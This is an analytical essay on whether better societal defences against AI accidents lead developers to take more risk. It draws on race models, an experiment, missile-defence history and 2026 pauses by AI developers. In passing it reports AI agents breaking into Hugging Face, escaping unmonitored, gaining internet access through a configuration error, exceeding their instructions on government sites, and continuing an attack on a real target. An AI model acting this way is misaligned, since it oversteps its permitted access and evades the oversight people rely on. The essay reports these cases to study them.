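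Firms may keep racing even when the danger is high. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that can't restart once they stop. A firm continues whatever its rival does if the danger is low. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop, but only if the other does. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if competitors paused too. In the model, though, both firms can continue until disaster if each thinks its rival may well be the kind that never stops.

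### The number of firms and the size of the prize

When there are many firms, they may also keep racing despite the danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. They find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more into speed and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that staying out of the race wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe that someone else caused, so it may as well try to win.

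This conflicts with the hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where high danger leads firms to pace themselves. One reason is that its firms can watch and respond to each other, while firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model choose only once. A firm that can't respond when a rival speeds up is less able to deter it from doing so. If firms race despite the danger, they have little restraint that hardening could weaken, though they might still spend less on safety if a catastrophe would harm them less.

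Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each motive makes labs hurry. In the model, three labs compete during a "takeoff" that starts with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one lab destroys what all three stood to gain. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range.

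| | Computing power used to advance capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same labs, but arriving early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One research limit for all labs, set to maximise their joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 percentage points. Impatience (discounting later gains) accounts for 0.25 points. The shared hazard adds 0.50, because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5. Under a common limit, a month of delay has to reduce the hazard by only 0.25 points.

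The large figure for the contest results partly from an assumption. Gan chose how much a head start matters so that racing labs would devote half of their computing power to research, which means the contest accounts for whatever the other motives don't. The contest's share of the added catastrophe risk also depends on the order in which the motives are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common limit, but removing it second closes only 39%, for an average of 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

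Gan also finds that labs offset only part of a safety gain by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across several such cases, speeding up offsets 26 to 34% of the gain, far less than in the safety-performance model. This is probably partly because the labs have little room to speed up. Raising the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 95% would shorten the takeoff only from 18 months to 14.6.

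Hardening differs from more productive safety research, but Gan's figures can be used to estimate roughly what it might do. Gan doesn't make this calculation. If hardening removed the same fraction of the hazard at every speed, each month of delay would prevent less hazard, so the labs would have less reason to wait. Removing 8% of the hazard would be enough to push research from 50% to 75% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 77%. Removing half would push research to its limit of 95%, but the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, compared with 50% without the extra speed.

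A limit on speed could preserve more of the benefit, but it would have to bind every lab. UChicago Harris reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, this helps only modestly. If one lab adopts the slow common pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the one from binding every lab.

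*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. Hardening might end that wait by making it less risky to go first.

### What people did in an experimental race

All of these models assume developers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe always earned 1.4 points more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who was ahead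 at the end won 100 points.

The risk was private. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 90% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 45% chance of losing those earnings.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. (They added the 10% group later.) Participants' general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

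The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Position in the race had a weaker and less certain association with choices. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048), but the association wasn't significant in another. If the participant had just chosen Unsafe while the rival chose Safe, a larger lead was instead associated with higher estimated odds of choosing Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect.

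The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its evidence. A rival's last move clearly predicted behaviour better than the level of risk did, but it is less clear that falling behind was also a better predictor than risk. The level of risk may also have had some effect that the experiment was too noisy to detect, since the most common rate of Unsafe play was lower in the 90% group. Because every participant had a rival, we can't tell from the experiment how people would have responded to the same risks without a race.

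If the result carries over to AI companies, hardening may embolden them less than the models predict. Players in the experiment bore all the risk they created, which should have made them more sensitive to it than a company is to a danger it shares with the world. But the setback struck only players who won or tied, so losing players had little to fear from gambling. A company that is behind can still suffer from a catastrophe, so it has more reason to be careful than they did, and protection could weaken that reason. And if hardening tempted even one company to release something dangerous, its rivals might follow, as participants tended to do after an Unsafe move.

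## Does protection lower expected harm from AI accidents?

No developer in these races wants the disaster that racing may cause. A missile shield can make a first strike a better move for a leader considering one, but making an accident less harmful can't make it a better move, because an accident doesn't help anyone win. An AI system that cuts off a city's power by mistake doesn't do so because the hospital has a generator.

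But protection can make the activity that causes accidents more attractive. If hospitals can get through a blackout safely, a power company may be more willing to let an AI run the grid, and each grid run by an AI adds another chance of a blackout. Developers may also release more capable systems, as in the models above. Whether people end up safer depends on how much more often accidents happen and how much less harm each one does.

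*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as unintentional failures, in which people or AI systems cause harm without realising the consequences of their decisions. It gives an example from an older technology, the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which was lost because of one missing hyphen. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also separates accidents from intentional attacks, because companies can insure against accidents but not against intentional attacks.

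It can be unclear whether an incident is an accident. Mythos 5 mistook its real target for a simulated one, but in replays it kept attacking despite evidence that the target was real. The arithmetic below is for clear accidents, such as an AI that misreads a sensor and shuts down a water plant.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that an accident has probability *p* and would do damage *D*, so the expected harm is *pD*. Hardening removes a share *h* of the damage, but people respond by taking more risk, and the probability rises to *p*′. The expected harm is now *p*′(1 − *h*)*D*. This is lower than before as long as

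p′/p < 1/(1 − h)

| Share of damage removed (*h*) | Growth in accident probability that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.43 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 0.95 | 20 times |

Wider use of AI can easily cancel the benefit of weak hardening. If backup systems prevent 30% of the damage, a company that lets its AI run 50% more power stations uses up the gain. With strong hardening, it takes a much larger expansion to do this, and each further improvement matters more. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the number of stations the AI can run before expected damage returns to its original level.

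Sometimes no response to protection could cancel its benefit, because a probability can't exceed one. If an accident has a 20% chance of happening and hardening removes 90% of the damage, expected harm falls by half even if the accident becomes certain. With the same hardening, a one-in-a-thousand accident could easily become ten times as likely, which would cancel the benefit. For accidents that keep happening, what matters is the number per year, which has no upper limit, so a large enough increase could always cancel the benefit. Repeated accidents may be the more realistic case, since Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life.

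The rule applies only to the increase in accidents that protection causes. Suppose protection halves the damage from each accident in a country, and accidents triple over five years. If cheaper AI would have doubled the number of accidents anyway, protection caused only the rise from double to triple the original number, a factor of 1.5. That is less than the doubling that would cancel the benefit of halving the damage, so the country is better off than it would have been without protection.

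Overestimating *h* is more dangerous. A company that believes its customers are 90% protected might accept three times the accident risk, expecting total harm to fall to 30% of what it was. If its customers are actually 50% protected, harm rises to 150% of what it was.

### Harm that hardening doesn't reach

So far, we have assumed that hardening reduces every kind of damage by the same share. Real measures reduce some kinds more than others. A generator keeps a ventilator running through a blackout, but it doesn't help the patient if the AI that controls the ventilator turns it off.

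Suppose a society faces a 10% chance of an ordinary accident with damage 10, and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe with damage 1,000. Each contributes 1 to the expected harm, for a total of 2. If hardening halves the damage from ordinary accidents but doesn't reduce the damage from catastrophes, the total falls to 1.5. If both probabilities then rise by a third, the total returns to 2.

| What hardening does | Expected harm from ordinary accidents | Expected harm from catastrophe | Total | Rise in both probabilities that cancels the gain |
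|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Halves ordinary damage | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Removes all ordinary damage | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Halves both kinds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| Removes 90% of both kinds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 900% |

Perfect protection against ordinary accidents reduces expected damage no more here than mediocre protection against everything, so the range of accidents that hardening covers matters as much as its strength. The *h* in the break-even rule has to be the share of all expected damage that hardening removes. In the second row, that share is only 25%, even though the measure works half of the time on the accidents it was designed for.

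The two probabilities needn't rise together, either. Once hardening has halved ordinary damage, a rise in the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.15% would cancel the gain by itself. If these are yearly figures, a catastrophe would happen on average once every 667 years instead of once every 1,000. Everyone would notice that ordinary accidents had become milder, but nobody could detect the added risk of catastrophe from experience. A company could honestly point to its improving record while total expected harm stayed the same.

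*The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that systems fail in ways their designers never anticipated, often despite careful planning. This favours measures that work regardless of what went wrong. For example, pumps that staff can run by hand will help with almost any software failure, whereas a filter that blocks one known type of faulty command won't stop other types.

### Stray missiles

Nuclear analysts also treated accidents separately. *Last Fifteen Minutes* (1996) puts the launch of a few Russian missiles by accident or without authorisation in a different class from a deliberate Russian attack. It calls a deliberate attack extremely unlikely and doubts that any defence could stop a massive one, but reports that some analysts thought the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch was significant and growing. (An unauthorised launch is no accident to the officer who orders it, but it is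 one to the government that owns the missile.)

Kent and Thaler made an exception for this class, and for missiles from third countries, in 1990, when they allowed that a limited defence might leave first-strike stability intact. The sinkhole in Kent's calculations began where the United States could stop about 4,000 warheads, but Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, the plan that President George H. W. Bush later adopted, was meant for attacks of up to 200, according to the Heritage Foundation's *For Strategic Defense*. A defence of that size would barely weaken a retaliation by thousands of warheads, which may explain the exception.

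Kent and Thaler weren't certain that a safe level of defence existed, though. They also considered only the incentive to strike first, so a defence could pass their test and still be a waste of money.

In January 1988, Senator Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, suggested that missile defence research might aim at an Accidental Launch Protection System, much smaller than President Reagan's proposed shield. In *A Defense Agenda for America's Next President*, Nunn (1988) described the aim as finding out whether a system offering "some protection" against an unauthorised or accidental launch was feasible and affordable. *Limited missile defenses*, a 1989 article in *Arms Control Today*, reports that Congress soon urged the Pentagon to give such a system priority. Some critics of Reagan's programme saw it as an alternative to a full shield, while some supporters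 saw it as the first step towards one.

Doubt about where a small defence would lead hurt Nunn's proposal. *Nunn's Right—Let's Defend*, an article in *Reason* magazine, describes liberals attacking Nunn for endangering the ABM Treaty, while conservatives complained that the plan was too limited to do any good. A rival government could also have been unsure where the plan would lead.

Other objections were about coverage. The Los Angeles Times editorial *In Too Deep* pointed out that a stray missile might be heading for any of 2,000 or 3,000 targets, so a defence against accidents might have to be larger than one meant only to make a deliberate attacker uncertain. Such a defence would also not protect against bombers or sabotage.

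The physicist Richard Garwin developed the technical case against a light defence in 1991, in an appendix to a letter that he and fellow physicist Hans Bethe sent to Nunn and his counterpart in the House of Representatives. Garwin (1991) argued that an unauthorised launch was as likely to involve a submarine's entire load of missiles as a single missile. A squadron of ten large Soviet missiles would carry 100 warheads. Even a defence that stopped 90% of them would let ten through, enough to destroy ten cities. As in the two-kinds example, the defence handles only the smaller accident well.

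Garwin also objected that the Soviet response could defeat a defence built only for accidents. Soviet planners would want to keep the ability to land one or two warheads on the United States in a limited war, so they would fit their missiles with countermeasures, such as a large balloon that hides the warhead's exact position. A missile launched by mistake would carry the same balloon, so the defence could fail to stop even one, which would lower *h*. Glaser and Fetter later worried that Russia might react in ways that made an accidental launch more likely, which would also raise *p*.

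Protection against AI accidents doesn't usually lead anyone to build systems that can defeat it. Nobody designs a grid-control system to get past hospital generators, so the generators keep working however many hospitals install them. AI built for hacking comes closest to an exception. As companies and governments harden their networks, anyone who wants a hacking system to remain useful will train it to break through better defences, and it will keep that skill if it escapes by accident. Hardening against escaped hacking systems may therefore become less effective over time, unlike hardening against blackouts.

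Garwin preferred to prevent accidents at their source by offering the Soviet Union technical help with its launch controls. This would protect the whole world, not just the United States, and would give Soviet planners no reason to add balloons. Nunn similarly proposed that countries put self-destruct devices on their missiles, as a cheaper and more effective safeguard than missile defence, according to *Strategic Weapons* (Cole, 2001). In a speech reported by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which he co-chaired, Nunn also called for the United States and Russia to take their weapons off hair-trigger alert.

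Protection can limit the harm from accidents that prevention fails to stop. The Heritage Foundation's *The ABM* argued that if a missile were launched by mistake, a president without missile defences could only do nothing or assume hostile intent and retaliate. A defence would let the president shoot the missile down instead, which might keep the accident from becoming a war. The effects of prevention and protection also multiply, so halving both the chance of an accident and the damage it does cuts expected harm to a quarter, provided that neither makes people less careful about the other.

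### Would fewer accidents mean fewer warnings?

Some people who worry about AI see a drawback even in hardening that works perfectly. A small disaster could act as a warning shot, alarming the public enough to get governments to prevent a larger one. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that pauses, deployment restrictions and mandatory oversight may become politically possible only after a concrete incident. Hardening that makes such incidents milder or less frequent might therefore leave society less prepared for a catastrophe.

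The two-kinds example shows roughly what this would take. Suppose that noticing an ordinary accident would lead governments to halve the chance of a later catastrophe. Suppose also that hardening both halves the ordinary damage and hides the accident, so that nobody reacts. Without hardening, expected harm is 1 from the ordinary accident and 0.95 from the catastrophe, because there is a 10% chance of a warning that halves the danger. With hardening, it is 0.5 from the ordinary accident and 1 from the catastrophe. Losing the warning adds 0.05 to expected harm, a tenth of the 0.5 that hardening prevents.

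If the catastrophe has a 1% chance instead of 0.1%, however, losing the warning adds 0.5 to expected harm, which cancels the entire gain from hardening. The objection is strongest for people who think that catastrophe is likely and that governments would respond well to a warning. If a warning would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 5%, losing it adds a tenth as much expected harm, and hardening is clearly better even at the higher risk.

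Some evidence suggests that attention depends on visible disruption. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that favours halting the development of more capable AI, compares two cyberattacks. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and the queues and panic buying that followed prompted the White House to step in. Backup fuel supplies would have spared drivers the queues and made the attack less memorable.

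But attention doesn't ensure a useful response. The post lists eight conditions for a warning shot to work, including that people blame AI for the event and turn against further AI development, and that somebody has a policy ready. It warns that governments might invest in resilience instead of prevention. For instance, an AI-assisted pandemic could become an argument for more AI in medicine. Yet the post also notes that COVID-19, which it says killed 15 to 35 million people, led to surprisingly little investment in stockpiles, air filtering or monitoring.

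*Will there be warning shots?* draws a similar lesson from COVID-19. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even a remote chance that a laboratory leak had caused the pandemic should have been enough to end research that makes viruses more dangerous, but in August 2025 such research was continuing largely unhindered. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* rejects the comparison and predicts that a major disaster caused by an AI lab would lead to real restrictions. One pandemic can't settle how governments would respond to an AI disaster, particularly as nobody has established that a laboratory caused it.

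The more serious difficulty is that people may draw the wrong lesson from a small accident. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to survive only disasters caused by relatively weak AIs, and they argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that the public may not connect such a disaster with the danger from much stronger systems. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping make a bioweapon, a company could say the AI had been too stupid to spot the trick and that the remedy was a smarter one.

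People may not even realise that AI caused the accident. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients by tampering with their machines. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad firmware update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has stopped following the story. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, concludes that a disaster works as a warning only to people who already understand what it would mean.

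Developers might keep racing even if they learn the correct lesson from a warning shot. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a warning shot that makes developers expect a worse catastrophe has little effect on the pressure to deploy first, because the winner takes nearly everything. The warning can even speed up a developer that trusts its own system more than its rival's. It helps only if it leads to rules that change what developers stand to gain or lose, such as liability for the damage.

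There is also a moral objection to leaving people exposed for the sake of a warning. The patients in Elmore's example would be harmed so that someone else might learn a lesson. *Warning shots*, written after the Hugging Face break-in, argues that such harm is unnecessary as well as grim, because incidents that kill nobody can also change minds. It points out that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

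People can still learn what went wrong in a hardened society if they report near misses. An opinion article in the Oman Observer, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, proposes that American officials and AI companies meet every week to examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities. These meetings would teach them much of what an accident would, though they would probably alarm the public less.

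AI engineers might learn less from such reports than engineers in other industries do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced it to a probable cause, a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, and changed its methods. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies don't understand their systems well enough to investigate failures this way, so they retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. If they are right, a government could learn from a near miss that a system is dangerous without its developer learning how to fix it.

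## Is there evidence that AI developers hold back less when defences improve?

AI developers sometimes hold back for safety, and did so several times in 2026, but there is almost no evidence on whether they hold back less when the rest of society becomes better protected. When companies have paused, improved safeguards and started again, the safeguards have so far been their own, so these cases don't show whether protecting society makes developers bolder.

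### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks and applied to the latest models the company intended to release. Meanwhile, engineers isolated the research computers more strictly and monitored more of the training. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that its models would behave well.

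The monitoring is better evidence of restraint than a promise would be, because it takes a lot of computing power. Detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a word or part of a word, and refer anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Before July, it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

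On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI defines this level in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or even to develop further. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had committed to halting development of such a model until it had specified good enough safeguards, but it had written both the threshold and the standard for passing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September and set out the safeguards. The model was on the market by 11 September, at most five weeks after the first warning.

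OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models on 20 September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The public learned of the pause some days later, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.

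OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving this work to offline environments and using the company's strongest models to look for ways out of them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added that the company could now stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

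During the September pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

The Chinese company Moonshot held back in a different way, by making its model worse at hacking. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It then published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run or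 modify it, so it can't withdraw the model if 81% turns out to be too high.

The largest case of developers holding back may involve models the public can't see. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

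| Case | What the developer held back | What it was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of some training, and its largest planned run | More secure research computers, wider monitoring, evidence of good behaviour |
| OpenAI, Astra | Some development, and release | Its own safeguards for a Critical model |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days of training its most capable models | Training without internet access |
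| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | A model that met its safety bar |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Some hacking skill | Nothing, since it released the model |

No developer in these cases said it was waiting for hospitals, banks or governments to become better protected. The cases show that developers respond to danger, especially danger that has just embarrassed them, but they don't show how developers respond to hardening.

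### How much of this was restraint?

OpenAI had reasons to slow down besides the danger, such as a shortage of computing power, and slowing down for those reasons doesn't count as restraint. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. The article also describes a staff meeting where chief executive Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing training, since it can use the chips to serve customers.

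Politics was another reason. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. As Beaumont notes, technology companies were then facing new pressure to answer for the abuse of their models. A company under that pressure may want to look careful as well as be careful. Outsiders can't separate the two motives, and the people making the decision may not separate them either.

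The pauses also lasted only about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, and the first covered just part of the company's training. The continuing cost of monitoring and the delays to research may have slowed the company more than the pauses did. OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no figure, so we can't calculate how much faster its research would have gone without the danger.

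METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report gives a further reason not to infer restraint from a good safety record. Anthropic had claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

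If METR is right, a developer could have had a low-risk model in July without holding back much. Better defences could have reduced its caution about catastrophe only slightly, because it had little to begin with. The models that Axios described in November may be different, because their developers seem to have much more to gain from releasing them and much more reason to hold them back. Trammell expected risk compensation to become strong in this situation. We can therefore learn little about how developers would behave with these models from the evidence that protection didn't embolden them in the past.

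### Letting defenders go first

A developer can plan from the start to release a model more widely once society is better protected. For example, it might first give a hacking model to software companies so they can fix the flaws it finds, then sell it to everyone else. If it waits for the repairs before selling the model, protection has led to wider release without anyone becoming careless.

The difference matters because a planned release can still be much safer than the alternatives. Suppose that releasing a model today without safeguards would cause expected damage of 100. Repairs would cut this to 10, and safeguards on the model would halve the damage in either case. Releasing it today with safeguards would therefore cause damage of 50, while releasing it after the repairs with safeguards would cause damage of 5. If the developer waited but then dropped the safeguards because the software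 now looked secure, the damage would be 10. This unplanned loss of care would double the damage compared with the original plan, but the public would still be better off than if the developer had released the model before the repairs.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, argues for letting defenders find and fix weaknesses before the ability to attack becomes widely available. It describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly lists "trust-based access" as a possible safeguard, which means giving a model only to people who aren't expected to misuse it.

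In its proposals, OpenAI seems to assume that powerful hacking tools will spread whether or not defenders are ready. If rival developers and thieves determine when the tools spread, fixing software doesn't make that happen sooner, so hardening can't embolden anyone in that way. Hardening would affect the timing if OpenAI itself widened access sooner because the repairs had gone well, but the company hasn't promised to do this, at least in these proposals.

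The launch of Astra doesn't settle the question either. The safeguards OpenAI set out in *Path to Astra* mostly concerned the model and its users, and included resistance to abuse by hackers, alignment and monitoring. OpenAI did not make the launch depend on what share of vulnerable systems their owners had patched. Astra came out during the defender's window, but there is no sign that progress in patching determined the launch date.

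### Society's defences in OpenAI's rules

The *Preparedness Framework* is another kind of evidence, because it records what OpenAI thought should affect its decisions before it had to make one about a particular model. Under the framework, OpenAI would become less strict in some areas but not in others if society became better protected.

Hacking is the clearest example. A model can reach OpenAI's "High" level, which requires strong safeguards before release, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". One way to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems. Both tests depend on how good the defences are. If banks and power companies improve their security, a model that could have broken into them last year may be unable to do so this year. It could then drop below the Critical level, and OpenAI could develop and release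 it under less demanding requirements even though the rules hadn't changed.

This would often be reasonable, since the model would be less dangerous to those banks. But the same model might still break into a small clinic that hadn't updated its software, and the clinic would lose the benefit of the stricter safeguards. OpenAI partly guards against this, because a model can also reach the High level by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The Critical level also has an alternative test, but it too refers to hardened targets.

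OpenAI's biological thresholds work differently. A model reaches the High level if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. Better air filters wouldn't change the result, because they don't affect how much the model helps. At the Critical level, OpenAI does mention society's defences, warning that a new pathogen could cause millions of deaths "with few available societal safeguards". Better pandemic defences would weaken that reason for caution. But OpenAI doesn't say that better defences would let it resume development, and it commits to contributing to pandemic preparedness.

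Defences could also affect which dangers OpenAI tracks at all. The company tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that the severe harm would be immediate or have no feasible remedy. A new remedy could therefore lead OpenAI to stop tracking a slow-acting danger, but not an immediate one.

In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, the danger that a model might manipulate people on a large scale, from its framework. It said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It still prohibited the use of its products for political manipulation and said it would continue to study persuasion. This is the closest the framework comes to leaving a danger for society to handle. But OpenAI didn't claim that society had become better at resisting manipulation, so the change isn't evidence that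 better defences emboldened the company. A critic could reasonably object that no public defence would cope with an extremely persuasive model, and that the company should keep checking whether it has built one.

### The clause about rivals

The framework is much more explicit about competitors. If another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

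- It judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much good OpenAI's own safeguards can do. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, a second company prevents less harm by refusing them. OpenAI would then become less strict because the world had become more dangerous, which is almost the reverse of risk compensation. Hardening could even make the clause harder to use, because if better defences made the rival's system less harmful, OpenAI's safeguards might again make a noticeable difference to the overall risk.

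The third condition would prevent some races to the bottom. Two developers with the same clause couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But the condition sets no fixed minimum, so if a third developer released a model with almost no safeguards, both could weaken their own considerably and still be stricter, provided they judged the overall risk to be about the same. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

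OpenAI's rules refer to rivals more directly than to society's defences. When the company's safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they must consider the "baseline risk" from other developers' models. The list of factors they must consider has no separate entry for how well protected the public is, though they could consider this when they assess how a disaster might happen. The emphasis on rivals fits the race experiment, in which a rival's last move predicted participants' choices better than the level of risk did. But a written permission shows only what a company wants to be free to do. OpenAI must announce any change, so it should be possible to tell if it uses the clause.

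The clause may also change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws, and said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation. In August it announced it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It also requires reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and before release. A safety case could make the role of outside defences much easier to see if the company has to write down that a model is acceptable partly because, for example, hospitals can cope with an outage.

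### Measurements from roads and racetracks

The best measurements of risk compensation come from driving. Peltzman estimated that riskier driving offset virtually all of the lives that new American car-safety rules should have saved. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found that NASCAR drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Pope and Tollison (2010) found that after NASCAR required head and neck restraints, accidents per race rose but serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, so riskier driving offset only part of the benefit. Together with the mixed results in Hedlund's review, these estimates range from no offset to a nearly complete one. They can't be used to estimate the offset for AI, particularly because racing drivers bear much of the danger themselves, while developers can pass most of it to others.

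### How researchers could measure the effect

Racing has many drivers, frequent races and public records of every crash. There are only a few leading AI developers, and they release major models a few times a year and keep most of their safety decisions private. Researchers would first need a way to track how careful developers are over time, such as the number of days between the end of training and release, the hours of safety testing, or the share of computing power used for monitoring.

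Simply comparing developers' behaviour before and after society improves its defences would be misleading. Governments and companies improve their defences when AI becomes more dangerous, and developers may take more care for the same reason. Developers could therefore become more careful as defences improve, even if those defences made them less careful than they would otherwise have been. A rival's release or a shortage of chips could also distort the comparison.

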